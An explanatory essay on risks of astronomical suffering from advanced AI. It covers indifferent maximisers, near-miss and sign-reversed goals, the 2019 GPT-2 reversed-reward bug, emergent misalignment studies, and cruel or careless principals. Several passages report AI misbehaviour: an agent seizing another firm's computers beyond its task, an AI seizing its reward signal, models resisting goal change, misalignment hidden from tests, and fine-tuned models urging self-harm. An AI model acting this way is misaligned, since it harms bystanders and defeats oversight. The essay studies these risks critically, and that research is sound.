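Metzinger (2021) argues in *Artificial Suffering* that blocking any one of the four conditions would prevent suffering, though he doesn't claim that a being that meets all four must suffer. If he is right, a program could register damage, treat it as bad and learn to avoid it without suffering, as long as it had no conscious model of itself. Metzinger also thinks that a superintelligence might represent its own frustrated preferences without suffering from them.

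Sotala and Gloor accept that suffering subroutines may be less common if suffering requires a specific kind of self-model. Metzinger's conditions for suffering probably exclude route-finding programs and most other simple software. They may not exclude robots that have to look after themselves, because Metzinger expects any robot with a transparent, conscious model of its body to identify with the bad states in that model, much as an animal does. A mining robot on a distant planet would need some model of its body to avoid destroying it, but nobody knows whether that model would work better if it were conscious.

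Metzinger's work also supports the other side of the argument. He considers suffering an extremely efficient invention of evolution because it keeps an organism from ignoring a threat and drives it to act. He warns that artificial suffering will become commercially attractive as soon as it helps AI systems learn faster, for example by giving them a motivation that works across many tasks and can't be switched off by the systems themselves. A company or superintelligence indifferent to its AI systems' welfare would then have a reason to make them suffer.

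There is no reliable way to test whether a machine is conscious. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (2023) describes several obstacles. Researchers disagree about which theory of consciousness is correct, and the leading theories are too vague to determine which machines are conscious. Behaviour that suggests consciousness in an animal is weaker evidence in a machine, which doesn't share the animal's ancestry or biology. Engineers can also build a system that shows a sign of consciousness but lacks the features the sign is supposed to indicate.

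Some philosophers believe that a machine organised exactly like a human brain would still not be conscious, because it would be made of the wrong material. If they are right, most of the risk of suffering from indifferent AI disappears. An AI that cares only about computing pi, for example, has little reason to keep biological people around when machines that cannot suffer can do the work.

The evolutionary evidence shows that suffering is one workable way to control behaviour. Some useful artificial minds would therefore plausibly suffer, but the evidence gives little reason to think that the ones that need the fewest resources would.

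### Which indifferent AIs would cause the most suffering?

Gloor argues that indifferent AIs could differ greatly in how much suffering they cause, depending on how hard their goals are to satisfy. He credits the underlying idea to Carl Shulman. He compares a "paperclip maximizer", whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, with a "paperclip protector", whose goal is only to keep one paperclip safe. Gloor thinks the protector might cause more suffering, because it would have more resources to spare for research, simulations and other computing that serves its goal indirectly.

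The reason is opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the AI could have done with the same resources. In the following example, where all the numbers are invented, each AI controls a million units of resources.

Every unit that the maximiser spends on research is a unit that it can't turn into paperclips, so the research must pay for itself in extra paperclips. Suppose that whenever it doubles its research budget, it gets 0.7 per cent more paperclips from each remaining unit. It then does best by spending about 1 per cent of its resources, or 10,000 units, on research. (If the paperclips made per unit grow in proportion to the research budget raised to the power *a*, the best share for research is *a*/(1 + *a*), and here *a* is 0.01.)

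The protector needs a few units to guard its paperclip and has no competing use for the rest. Even a simulation that makes the loss of the paperclip one trillionth less likely is worth running if the computers would otherwise be idle. The protector might spend 900,000 units studying possible accidents, enemies and alien civilisations, and keep the others in reserve.

Finally, suppose that one in every thousand units that either AI uses for such computing contains suffering minds. The table also includes a less favourable assumption about each AI.

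| Invented case | Units spent on research and simulations | Units containing suffering minds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, research pays little (0.7 per cent per doubling) | 10,000 | 10 |
| Maximiser, research pays well (41 per cent per doubling) | about 333,000 | about 333 |
| Protector, uses most of its spare resources | 900,000 | 900 |
| Protector, soon runs out of useful things to compute | 1,000 | 1 |

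On the original assumptions, the protector creates 90 times as much suffering as the maximiser. If research is productive enough that the maximiser spends a third of its resources on it, the protector creates less than three times as much. If the protector soon runs out of useful things to compute, it creates the least suffering of all. It might have reason to stop early, since a huge workforce could malfunction and new settlements could attract rivals' attention. Gloor's conclusion thus depends on the protector continuing to find small benefits in more computing after the maximiser has decided that research is no longer worthwhile.

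The example also leaves out the work of turning galaxies into paperclips. If the maximiser spent millions of years building its factories with workers who suffered as they built, it could cause more suffering than the protector's simulations.

Gloor draws a practical lesson from the comparison. An AI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards certain behaviour, might come to value the reward signal itself and take control of it. It could then keep its reward at the maximum with few resources, so it would resemble the protector. If protectors do cause more suffering, safety work on this type of AI would be especially valuable. Gloor's examples of such work are methods for interrupting these systems safely and for giving them better goals.

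As a counterpoint, he suggests that a protector may be easier to bargain with. A galaxy is worth almost nothing to it, so another AI could get most of its resources for little in return, such as a promise to help guard the paperclip. A maximiser would use those resources to make paperclips. In the invented example, a protector that traded away 890,000 of the 900,000 units it would have used for simulations would have only 10,000 left for them, the same as the maximiser in the first row. An AI that cared about suffering could reduce it further by asking the protector to avoid simulations with sentient minds.

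This helps only if there is someone to bargain with. A protector that had become a singleton would face no rivals nearby, though it might eventually meet other civilisations in space. Bargaining between powerful AIs could also fail and lead to threats or war.

### What an AI exceeding its authority would show

A company might ask an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to analyse a large dataset. The agent might then take over another firm's computers without permission because the extra processing power would help it finish.

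Such a case would support the claim that an AI may gather resources nobody meant it to have because they are useful for another purpose. The agent would harm the other firm only as a side effect of its task.

An agent taking over a firm's computers would be weaker evidence about the agent's ultimate goals, since it might have taken an assigned task too far without having any long-term goal of its own. People could also still stop it, whereas Gloor's argument concerns an AI that nobody can overrule. The takeover would be much smaller in scale than settling galaxies, building a workforce or simulating the history of life.

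The case would provide no evidence about suffering. Investigators could use records of the agent's actions and reasoning to find out what it did, and to some extent why, but not whether it felt anything. A written statement from the agent that it was in distress would prove little, because language models learn to write from text in which people describe their feelings. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* concludes that researchers have no credible checklist for deciding whether a language model is conscious. Such a case would be a reason to think a future AI more likely to exceed its authority, but it would give no new reason to believe that the minds the AI created would suffer.

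## AI that almost has the intended values

An AI that only wants to calculate pi would create minds only when they help with the calculation, and it might not need many. An AI that wants to fill the universe with happy people would use almost all its resources to create minds. If it were slightly wrong about what makes people happy, the mistake would affect nearly every mind in existence. An AI with almost the intended values could therefore cause more suffering than one that doesn't care about anyone.

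In the invented paperclip maximiser example, the AI controls a million units of resources, ten of which contain suffering minds. Suppose another AI turns 990,000 of its million units into people it expects to be happy, but a mistake leaves them all in distress. Even if each of these units contained only a thousandth as much suffering as one of the maximiser's ten, the total would be 99 times as great. Someone who thinks that no amount of mild distress can outweigh torture would reject this comparison. Mild distress also wouldn't meet the 2017 definition of a suffering risk, so the mistake would have to make at least some of the lives hellish to count as one.

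### How a nearly correct goal goes wrong

On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines people asking an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Gloor calls his version of this case "miserable creatures". Because the AI isn't trying to hurt anyone, Tomasik expects each mind to suffer far less than one designed to suffer.

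Sotala and Gloor's category of flawed realization also includes an AI that understands suffering but gives it too little weight. Such an AI might learn its values from what people have approved of, including people in the past. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth argued that it could cause improper sexual dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that took such views too seriously might allow agony to prevent something most people now consider trivial. It might also pick up the human tendency to celebrate cruelty and treat some suffering as desirable.

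Gloor calls near misses that come from bad reasoning "black swans". A simple example is an AI that starts with a mistaken probability. Evidence changes a probability by multiplying the starting odds, so a reasoner who starts at exactly zero stays there whatever the evidence. An AI that began certain that computer minds cannot suffer would never discover that its computer workers were in agony, even though it would help them if it knew. It would treat them just as an indifferent AI would, so this kind of near miss is not obviously worse than indifference.

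Gloor thinks near misses become more likely if scientists learn to emulate whole human brains on computers before they build other kinds of advanced AI. Later AI designs would then probably resemble brains and have more human-like values, including some that are nearly right.

### Reversed values

In the most extreme near miss, the AI has the right values with the wrong sign. Suppose a function V scores every possible future, giving higher scores to futures that are better by human standards. (Humanity may not have a single consistent V, as Tomasik notes.) The developers tell the AI to maximize V, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it. The AI then maximizes −V, and so minimizes V.

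The numbers in this table are invented. In the last column, every future worse than an empty universe gets the same score as an empty one.

| Future | V | −V | V without the "worse than empty" scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing people everywhere | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Nothing but paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Miserable people, by accident | −40 | 40 | 0 |
| Minds designed for torment | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

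An AI that maximises V chooses the first row, and one that maximises −V chooses the last. The second AI would search for the worst possible future as thoroughly as the intended AI would have searched for the best.

The error could come from a programmer, or from a cosmic ray that changes one bit of the computer's memory. Tomasik recalls getting physics problems right in college except for a minus sign. He also cites an email from 2016, when hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A colleague asked the campaign's IT staff whether the warning was real, and Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email". Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". An unintelligible reply would have protected Podesta as well as a correct one.

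If the sign of V is wrong, a more accurate description of human values makes the future worse. If campaigners had persuaded everyone to care about insects before the makers wrote V, an AI with the sign reversed would fill the universe with tormented insects as well as tormented people. Concern for animals could also backfire without a sign error. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so if the computation needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, an AI could simulate about 28 cows with the computation needed for one human. Anyone who counts a cow's misery as more than a twenty-eighth of a human's would then prefer a botched future full of miserable humans to one full of miserable cows.

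Tomasik also makes a rough calculation about whether it is good for anyone to care about suffering at all. Suppose that by default the future would contain a millionth of the physically possible amount of suffering. Concern for suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while a sign error would produce the full amount. If the chance of a sign error is greater than one in a million, the concern seems to do more harm than good.

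This calculation assumes that the reversed AI creates suffering only because somebody put concern about suffering into its goals. But nearly everyone already hates torture, so almost any full description of human values would include that hatred. Tomasik points out that negative utilitarianism, which only tries to reduce suffering, has the same worst future as classical utilitarianism, which also values happiness. A campaign against suffering would therefore increase the danger much less than the calculation suggests, except where it adds new kinds of victims. Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering is good on balance, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

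### Keeping designs away from the worst outcomes

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to make this kind of error impossible. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, last updated in December 2017, he defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI causing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that no simple error should be able to turn an AI's design into one with such an outcome. An AI that contains V fails this requirement, because flipping one sign turns V into −V. An extortionist could also learn from V which threat would work best against the AI.

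An AI's makers might add a decoy to its goals to distract it if the sign of those goals flips. The decoy is a term W, according to which the worst possible event is that a particular meaningless string of characters appears on a piece of paper. If the sign flips, the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI would want to get rid of the decoy. It wants the event never to happen, and it can work out that people would cause the event only because W is among its goals. It would therefore leave W out when it builds its successor, which would leave V unprotected. He suggests fixing the decoy by choosing an event that nobody cares about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W would no longer prevent it. The makers would also have to give W enough weight that the AI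 puts a little effort into preventing the event, but not so much that it neglects everything else.

His preferred solution is never to give an early AI a full description of human values. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. This general rule would keep it from causing horrors without a list of them, which an error could turn into a list of aims. If the AI learns from labelled examples, the labellers could use a single label, "bad", for death and for everything worse than death, as in the last column of the table. When the sign flips, the paperclips and both kinds of misery all have the same score, so the AI has no reason to prefer torment.

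An AI that is taught what people value but not what they hate has no reason to avoid torment. A reader of the Arbital entry objects that such an AI would be indifferent if it had to choose between human extinction and something far worse, and that it would refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die. Another reader doubts that anyone can teach an AI what people value without teaching it what they hate, because preferences are comparisons. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that state with pain.

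Yudkowsky doesn't ask for the same distance from ordinary catastrophes. In his view, any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, and developers can at best prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. Likewise, a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close to one that gives −34, and nobody worries much about that. He thinks far fewer designs would lead to hellish outcomes, since most simple goals would merely kill everyone, so developers should be able to stay well away from those designs.

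### A reversed reward in 2019

Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed a sign while fine-tuning (further training) the language model GPT-2. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes the project, which aimed to make the model continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People compared possible continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the language model's reward. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from natural language.

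With this method, the ideal model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), where ρ is the probability under the original model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In an invented example with β = 1, the original model writes a neutral continuation 90 per cent of the time (reward 0), a cheerful one 9 per cent of the time (reward 3) and an obscene one 1 per cent of the time (reward −8). The trained model writes cheerful text about two thirds of the time and almost never writes obscene text. If the rewards change sign but the penalty still works, the model writes obscene text, which people disliked most, 97 per cent of the time.

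Something similar happened at OpenAI when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model sought negative text while staying close to natural language. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit passages very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening was. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop the training, as workers in Toyota's factories can stop the production line.

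This case shows that a competent team can reverse an AI's goal by accident, and that the result can be fluent and extremely bad. It also fits Yudkowsky's concern, because the reversed model used the raters' clear signal about what to avoid as a guide to what to produce. But the model only wrote text, nobody suffered on a large scale, and the model could not stop the team from correcting the mistake the next morning. We can infer little from this case about how often such errors would get past the much more careful checks that people would presumably apply to a superintelligence.

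### Emergent misalignment

In later experiments, researchers gave language models bad examples in one narrow area, and the models behaved badly in many others. The Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to the discovery of this effect, which is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. In answer to questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money fast and advocated the eradication of humans.

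Other researchers have produced the effect with incorrect advice, with reward hacking (in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored) and even with training examples that look harmless one by one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one trained narrowly on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its training area eight times. The medicine model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the finance model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent. Most answers were still acceptable, whereas an AI that maximised −V would give a good answer only if it was trying to deceive someone.

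In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They tried several training schedules to get a model to learn the narrow task without the broader change, but none clearly worked.

In most studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and the researchers count low-scoring answers as misaligned. These percentages therefore depend on which model does the scoring, where the researchers set the cut-off and which questions they ask. Some studies have used fewer than ten questions. A model that has merely become less competent can also look misaligned.

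Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark to deal with these problems. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items on eight kinds of behaviour, one of which is hostility to humans. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. This is good evidence that the bad answers cause the effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A model with a rate of 30 per cent might mostly flatter users and invent facts, or it might mostly express contempt for people, and only the contempt has much to do with suffering risks.

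Emergent misalignment is not quite a near miss, because researchers typically cause it by deliberately training a model on bad examples. It is still relevant to Yudkowsky's idea of distance between designs, because it suggests that a well-behaved assistant and a hostile one can be very close together. According to the studies that Domingues and colleagues review, researchers can cause the effect with a rank-one adapter, about the smallest add-on to a model's internal weights that anyone uses. A model trained on human writing has also learned from countless descriptions of torture and contains information about what people hate, which is the information Yudkowsky wanted to keep out of early AI systems.

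Language models weaken Gloor's assumption that an uncontrolled AI's goals would rarely involve sentient beings, since these models often go wrong in ways that involve people. DiGiovanni likewise suggests that an AI trained on human data might imitate human vengefulness, and gives Bing's chatbot as an example.

None of this shows that an AI would create suffering on an astronomical scale. The models wrote hostile answers, but the experiments give no evidence of a lasting goal that they would pursue if they had the power. When they called for eradicating humanity, they were proposing extinction rather than endless torment. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model had already learned from its training text, others that the model infers bad intentions from the examples, and others that the effect comes from the training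 process itself. The first explanation would be the most worrying for suffering risks, because a small error could then bring out a character that wants to do harm.

### Could partial progress in alignment make things worse?

DiGiovanni warns that small improvements in alignment could increase the risk of near misses. Tomasik compares this risk to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0 and 100 per cent and highest somewhere between. Near misses would hardly ever happen without any alignment research, because AI would have goals unrelated to human values, and they would never happen with perfect research. The risk is highest somewhere in the middle, and whether more research would reduce it depends on which side of that peak the world is on.

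A simple model makes the claim easier to test. Suppose developers must first make the AI care about the things people care about, and then get the details right. If they fail at the first step, the AI is indifferent and causes one unit of suffering. If they succeed at the first step but get the details wrong, the result is a near miss, which causes N units. If they succeed at both, there is no suffering. If each step succeeds with probability x, the expected suffering is (1 − x) + x(1 − x)N.

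| Chance of success at each step | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Aligned AI | Expected suffering, N = 0.5 | N = 2 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 75% | 19% | 6% | 0.84 | 1.13 | 2.63 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.63 | 1 | 3 |
| 75% | 25% | 19% | 56% | 0.34 | 0.63 | 2.13 |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 81% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1 |

If near misses are less bad than indifferent AI, all progress helps. If they are twice as bad, progress does harm at first, and the world is better off than at the start only once x passes 50 per cent. If they are ten times as bad, x must pass 90 per cent, and if they are N times as bad, it must pass 1 − 1/N. The claim that partial progress could raise suffering risk is therefore correct if near misses are much worse than indifference and developers are unlikely to get almost everything right.

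The strongest reason to doubt that N is large is that most mistakes about human values lead to worthless futures rather than hellish ones. An AI that had every human value right except the importance of consciousness might fill the universe with machines that act cheerful but feel nothing. Tomasik makes a similar point, and adds that a near-miss AI might know enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid simulating them. He doesn't think near misses obviously involve more suffering overall.

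But N is an average over all near misses, so a few terrible ones could dominate it. If 99 in 100 near misses contain no suffering and the other contains 1,000 times as much as an indifferent AI causes, N is 10. The answer then depends on how likely an error like a reversed sign is, which nobody can estimate well, and on how much weight one gives to very unlikely disasters.

Developers might also notice near misses and correct them, which would make the middle of the curve less dangerous. Sign errors should be easy to catch, because a reversed AI behaves horribly as soon as anyone tests it. Tomasik suggests using error-correcting memory and having independent teams each write down the AI's goals. Subtler errors are harder to see. Many tests would miss the suffering of people who always say they are content. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment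 only hid it, so the models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a particular context triggered it.

Small near misses already happen among people. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, and Tomasik describes how this has become a business in which hunters trap animals to sell for release and then trap them again. This trade exists because people feel compassion for animals. Tomasik still presumes that human concern for animals currently prevents more suffering than it causes, so the example shows only that good intentions can backfire.

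The model also suggests that the safest alignment research is work on getting the details right, which always reduces expected suffering. Making AI care about human concerns increases expected suffering if the chance of getting the details wrong is greater than 1/N, or 10 per cent when N = 10. This supports Gloor's proposal to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first. He asks, for example, whether it is more dangerous to write down an AI's goals explicitly or to have it work out what people would want, and whether an AI that accepts correction would reduce the risk. Tomasik also prefers research on avoiding near misses to doing more or less alignment work, partly because many people have other strong reasons to want alignment to succeed, such as the happiness that an aligned AI could create.

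## AI that carries out harmful or careless human aims

If alignment research succeeds, developers can give a superintelligence exactly the aims they choose. Indifferent machines and mistakes in specifying aims are then no longer a danger, so suffering depends on the aims themselves. Some principals want others to suffer, and some don't want suffering but won't give up anything to prevent it. A society might also hand control to an AI that holds its ordinary values, including habits that later generations would have abandoned.

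If an AI offers an equally effective plan that causes no suffering and takes no extra resources, a careless principal accepts it, but a cruel one refuses because the suffering is the purpose. Painless methods that take few resources therefore help against carelessness but not cruelty. If an AI rules alone, there may be nobody to accept or refuse the offer, so the outcome depends on whether the AI's values lead it to look for painless methods.

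### Principals who want others to suffer

Gloor gives the example of retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, when held by people who count a whole outgroup as wrongdoers. Other people simply enjoy cruelty. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, ask what such people might do with advanced technology. They define malevolent people as those with very high levels of some of the traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism.

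Althaus and Baumann see these traits in Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film again and again. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Althaus and Baumann imagine a ruler of this kind who has an aligned AI and can upload his mind to a computer, so that he would never die and nobody would be left to restrain him.

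Althaus and Baumann point out several weaknesses in the historical evidence. Researchers cannot give personality tests to dead dictators. Historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. Political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than personality does. Against this, they name rulers who came to power in fairly autocratic systems and governed more kindly, such as Juan Carlos I of Spain and Mikhail Gorbachev. 80,000 Hours rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended" in *Risks from malevolent actors*, because it knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

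*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later paper by Althaus and other co-authors, focuses on belief rather than personality. It defines ideological fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. All three matter. A Nazi who was unsure of his theories might change his mind, and someone who hated an outgroup but refused to use violence would do much less damage.

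By their count, fanaticism was a major cause of all but two of the ten worst episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800, the First World War and King Leopold's rule of the Congo. They attribute 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. They made these classifications themselves and consider many debatable, but they are confident that fanaticism contributed to most of the deaths.

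These figures include only intentional killing, not accidental famines or factory farming, so they can't show that cruelty is more dangerous than carelessness. Althaus and co-authors defend the choice by arguing that intentions will matter more as technology improves. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation, for example, have fallen sharply since 1800 because people wanted to prevent them and learned how. That reasoning works for harms that the people with the technology want to end, but less well for factory farming, which technology has made cheaper and whose victims have no say.

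#### How many people want eternal punishment?

Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked whether, if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They then counted the respondents who agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. These respondents made up 11 to 14 per cent of those analysed in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

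Even with these strict conditions, the result is still weak evidence of what people would do. The samples were not representative, the translations may have shifted the meaning of the questions, and paid respondents may click through a survey without thinking. Many gave inconsistent answers. Agreeing with a statement about hell is also very different from creating one. The correlation with sadism was only 0.25, so something other than sadism explains most of the variation in people's answers.

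Even if everyone who agreed meant it, punishing people alive today would not produce a suffering risk for a very long time. If 1 per cent of the world's eight billion people were punished, the suffering of those 80 million would take about 125,000 years to match the generous estimate for all of human history, and about six million billion years to match the estimate for wild animals. The danger lies in a much larger population. If fanatics held 1 per cent of ten million galaxies, with eight billion people around each star, and punished one person in a thousand, there would be 2 × 10^23 victims at a time, and their suffering would match the wild-animal estimate in two and a half years.

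Althaus and co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and expect most believers to consider the idea blasphemous. They worry that people might build one because they misread their own religion, want to make scripture literally true or need an excuse for sadism. Secular regimes could build one for "traitors". They also imagine a superintelligence that flatters its user so thoroughly that it reshapes the world to fit his beliefs, and might build a hell that he expects to exist but never asked for. This case could count as either a near miss or obedience to a cruel principal, because the AI follows his beliefs faithfully but may be doing something he would have forbidden.

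#### Would such people gain control?

Fanatical governments are currently weak. Althaus and co-authors regard only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and together these produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's economic output. Fanatics also quarrel with potential allies and reject useful evidence. For example, Nazi Germany's hostility to "Jewish physics" contributed to the failure of its nuclear programme.

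But fanatics might get advanced AI without building it, by stealing it or seizing a state that has it. Most fanatics who have gained power did so through coups or revolutions. The most totalitarian regimes have also been hard to remove from inside. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and North Korea's government has survived since 1948. AI surveillance could make an uprising even harder. Althaus and co-authors think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to conquer the world, but they take seriously a third possibility, in which fanatics permanently hold a small territory that nobody else is willing or able to invade.

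A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that the emphasis on fanatics makes everyone else look better than they are. In Indonesia in 1965–66, killers murdered between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement and intelligence from Western powers that spoke of freedom and order. One reason Althaus gives for singling out fanatics is that, once there is plenty for everyone, political disputes will concern basic values more than jobs or prices, and fanatics' values may leave no room for compromise. Both points could be right, since confident moderates can cause enormous harm but are more likely to stop when the harm no longer serves a purpose.

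### Principals who do not care

Most people who cause suffering today do not want to. The harm is also unwanted in several of Leighton and Veldran's misuse scenarios, such as one where companies monitor workers so closely that the workers lose their independence. Gloor describes three ways a superintelligence could multiply the effects of such attitudes.

*Anthropocentrism.* The principals and their AI care only about humans, so the AI treats every other mind as the pi calculator would.

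*Uncooperative maximising.* Here the AI counts suffering but weighs it against happiness, and ignores people who think suffering matters more. Suppose the AI controls a million units of resources. If it expands in the quickest way, 1,000 units will contain suffering workers and 999,000 will contain happy people, a net total of 998,000. A painless method would waste 2 per cent of the resources and leave 980,000 happy units. The AI therefore chooses the method that causes suffering, and would switch only if the painless method wasted less than 0.2 per cent.

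Gloor suggests that an AI willing to cooperate with people who prioritise reducing suffering could avoid most of it by giving up perhaps no more than 15 per cent of the happy lives. The figure is an illustration, not an estimate. Whether an AI that doesn't cooperate has done anything wrong depends on one's moral theory.

*Private control without rules.* If the AI's makers gave everyone alive an equal share of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach of the fastest probes, each person would get about half a galaxy to rule as they liked. If computer minds can suffer, then however kind the average owner was, one owner could match the wild-animal estimate in less than three weeks by using the energy of a single star to run 10^25 tormented minds.

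Dividing power equally still has an advantage over giving it all to one person, because it makes the worst outcome far less likely. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fill their territory with torment if nobody stopped them. Equal shares among 8 billion people would produce 800,000 cruel owners, who together would hold 0.01 per cent of the territory. A single ruler picked at random would probably do no harm, but would have a one in 10,000 chance of filling all of it with torment. The expected suffering is the same, but equal division makes some astronomical suffering almost certain.

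But rulers are not picked at random. If people who seize power are a hundred times as likely to be cruel as the average person, a single ruler causes a hundred times as much suffering on average as an equal division would. Under an equal division, the AI that hands out the galaxies could also enforce a simple ban on torture, and most owners would lose nothing they wanted. Nobody could impose that ban on a sole ruler who controlled the AI.

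### An AI left in charge with today's values

The third case needs no villain and no unusually selfish principal. A society might build an AI that faithfully reflects how it lives now and then let it run things. Leighton and Veldran warn that such a society's blind spots could become "durable features of the future". Their argument depends on lock-in and has four steps:

1. Every society so far has accepted practices that later generations condemned, so ours probably does too.
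2. Societies have corrected these practices through argument, protest and the replacement of old people by young ones.
3. A capable AI tends to protect its goals from change.
4. Mistakes that people would otherwise have corrected may therefore last, and the AI may spread them.

Factory farming is the clearest example. If each of the 70 billion land animals that people kill for meat each year suffers for a year, the practice adds 7 × 10^10 years of suffering annually. The table compares three futures in which every planet with farms adds that much suffering each year.

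| Future | Years of animal suffering |
|---|---|
| People abolish factory farming after another century | 7 × 10^12 |
| An AI maintains it on Earth for a billion years | 7 × 10^19 |
| An AI maintains it on 7,000 planets for a billion years | about 5 × 10^23 |

Lock-in on Earth multiplies the suffering from factory farming by ten million, but the total is still thousands of times smaller than the generous estimate for wild animals. Only the third future matches that estimate, so by this measure factory farming becomes a suffering risk only if it both lasts and spreads.

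Most customers want meat and don't care whether an animal suffered for it, so an AI that gave them what they wanted would abandon animal farming if it could grow meat more cheaply without animals. The risk that animal farming continues is greatest if people value the traditional method itself, or if farming animals remains slightly cheaper and their suffering is given no weight. An AI could also prolong animal farming by making it more efficient.

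The outcome also depends on what the AI treats as evidence of people's values. Many people buy factory-farmed meat and also say that cruelty to animals is wrong. An AI that learned from their purchases would keep the farms, while one that learned from their stated principles might close them. AI governance documents would give it little help. A study published by the Center for Reducing Suffering found that most of those it examined ignore animals' interests, and that the few that mention animals usually treat them as resources or parts of an ecosystem.

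The argument is weakest at its second step, because moral change can be for the worse. A society whose values stay open to revision might extend its concern to animals, but it might also fall under the control of fanatics. Locking in a ban on torture would protect against that. The case against lock-in is therefore strongest for the values people have examined least, and much weaker for the few prohibitions that nearly everyone has reason to keep.

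### What should the AI be aligned with?

"Aligned" can refer to three different targets, and they have different consequences for suffering.

Alignment with task preferences means doing what a user wants on a particular task, such as fixing a program or drafting an email. This is the easiest target, because people can demonstrate good results and companies will pay for it. It does little to change what users are trying to achieve. A developer can train the AI to refuse requests for weapons, but an AI that helps an agricultural company cut costs may never consider how the cuts affect the company's animals.

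An AI that targets human values aims at what people in general value. Those values would include a widespread hatred of torture, which makes this target safer than obedience to one user. They would also include today's indifference to animals and unfamiliar minds, as the factory farming example illustrates. Since people disagree, someone also has to decide whose values count.

Idealized values are what people would care about if they knew more and had thought for longer. The best-known proposal based on them is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". This approach is most promising where carelessness comes from ignorance. Someone who eats fish because he believes they feel nothing might change his mind if he learned that they do, but someone who already knows and doesn't care might not.

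| Target | Cruel principal | Careless principal | AI left in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task preferences | Carries out the cruelty unless its training makes it refuse | Overlooks the side effects | Has no instructions about suffering |
| Human values | May refuse, if the values are not only his | Keeps today's blind spots | Keeps today's blind spots, perhaps forever |
| Idealized values | Depends on whether reflection would change him | Helps if ignorance is the cause | Might correct blind spots |

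Althaus and co-authors doubt that idealization would help with fanatics. A person who believes he already has God's final word sees nothing to improve. If he became more like the person he wishes he were, he might be more devout and more ruthless. They imagine a theocratic ruler in 2040 who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands. To enlighten him, an AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about him might prefer to change the world to fit his beliefs.

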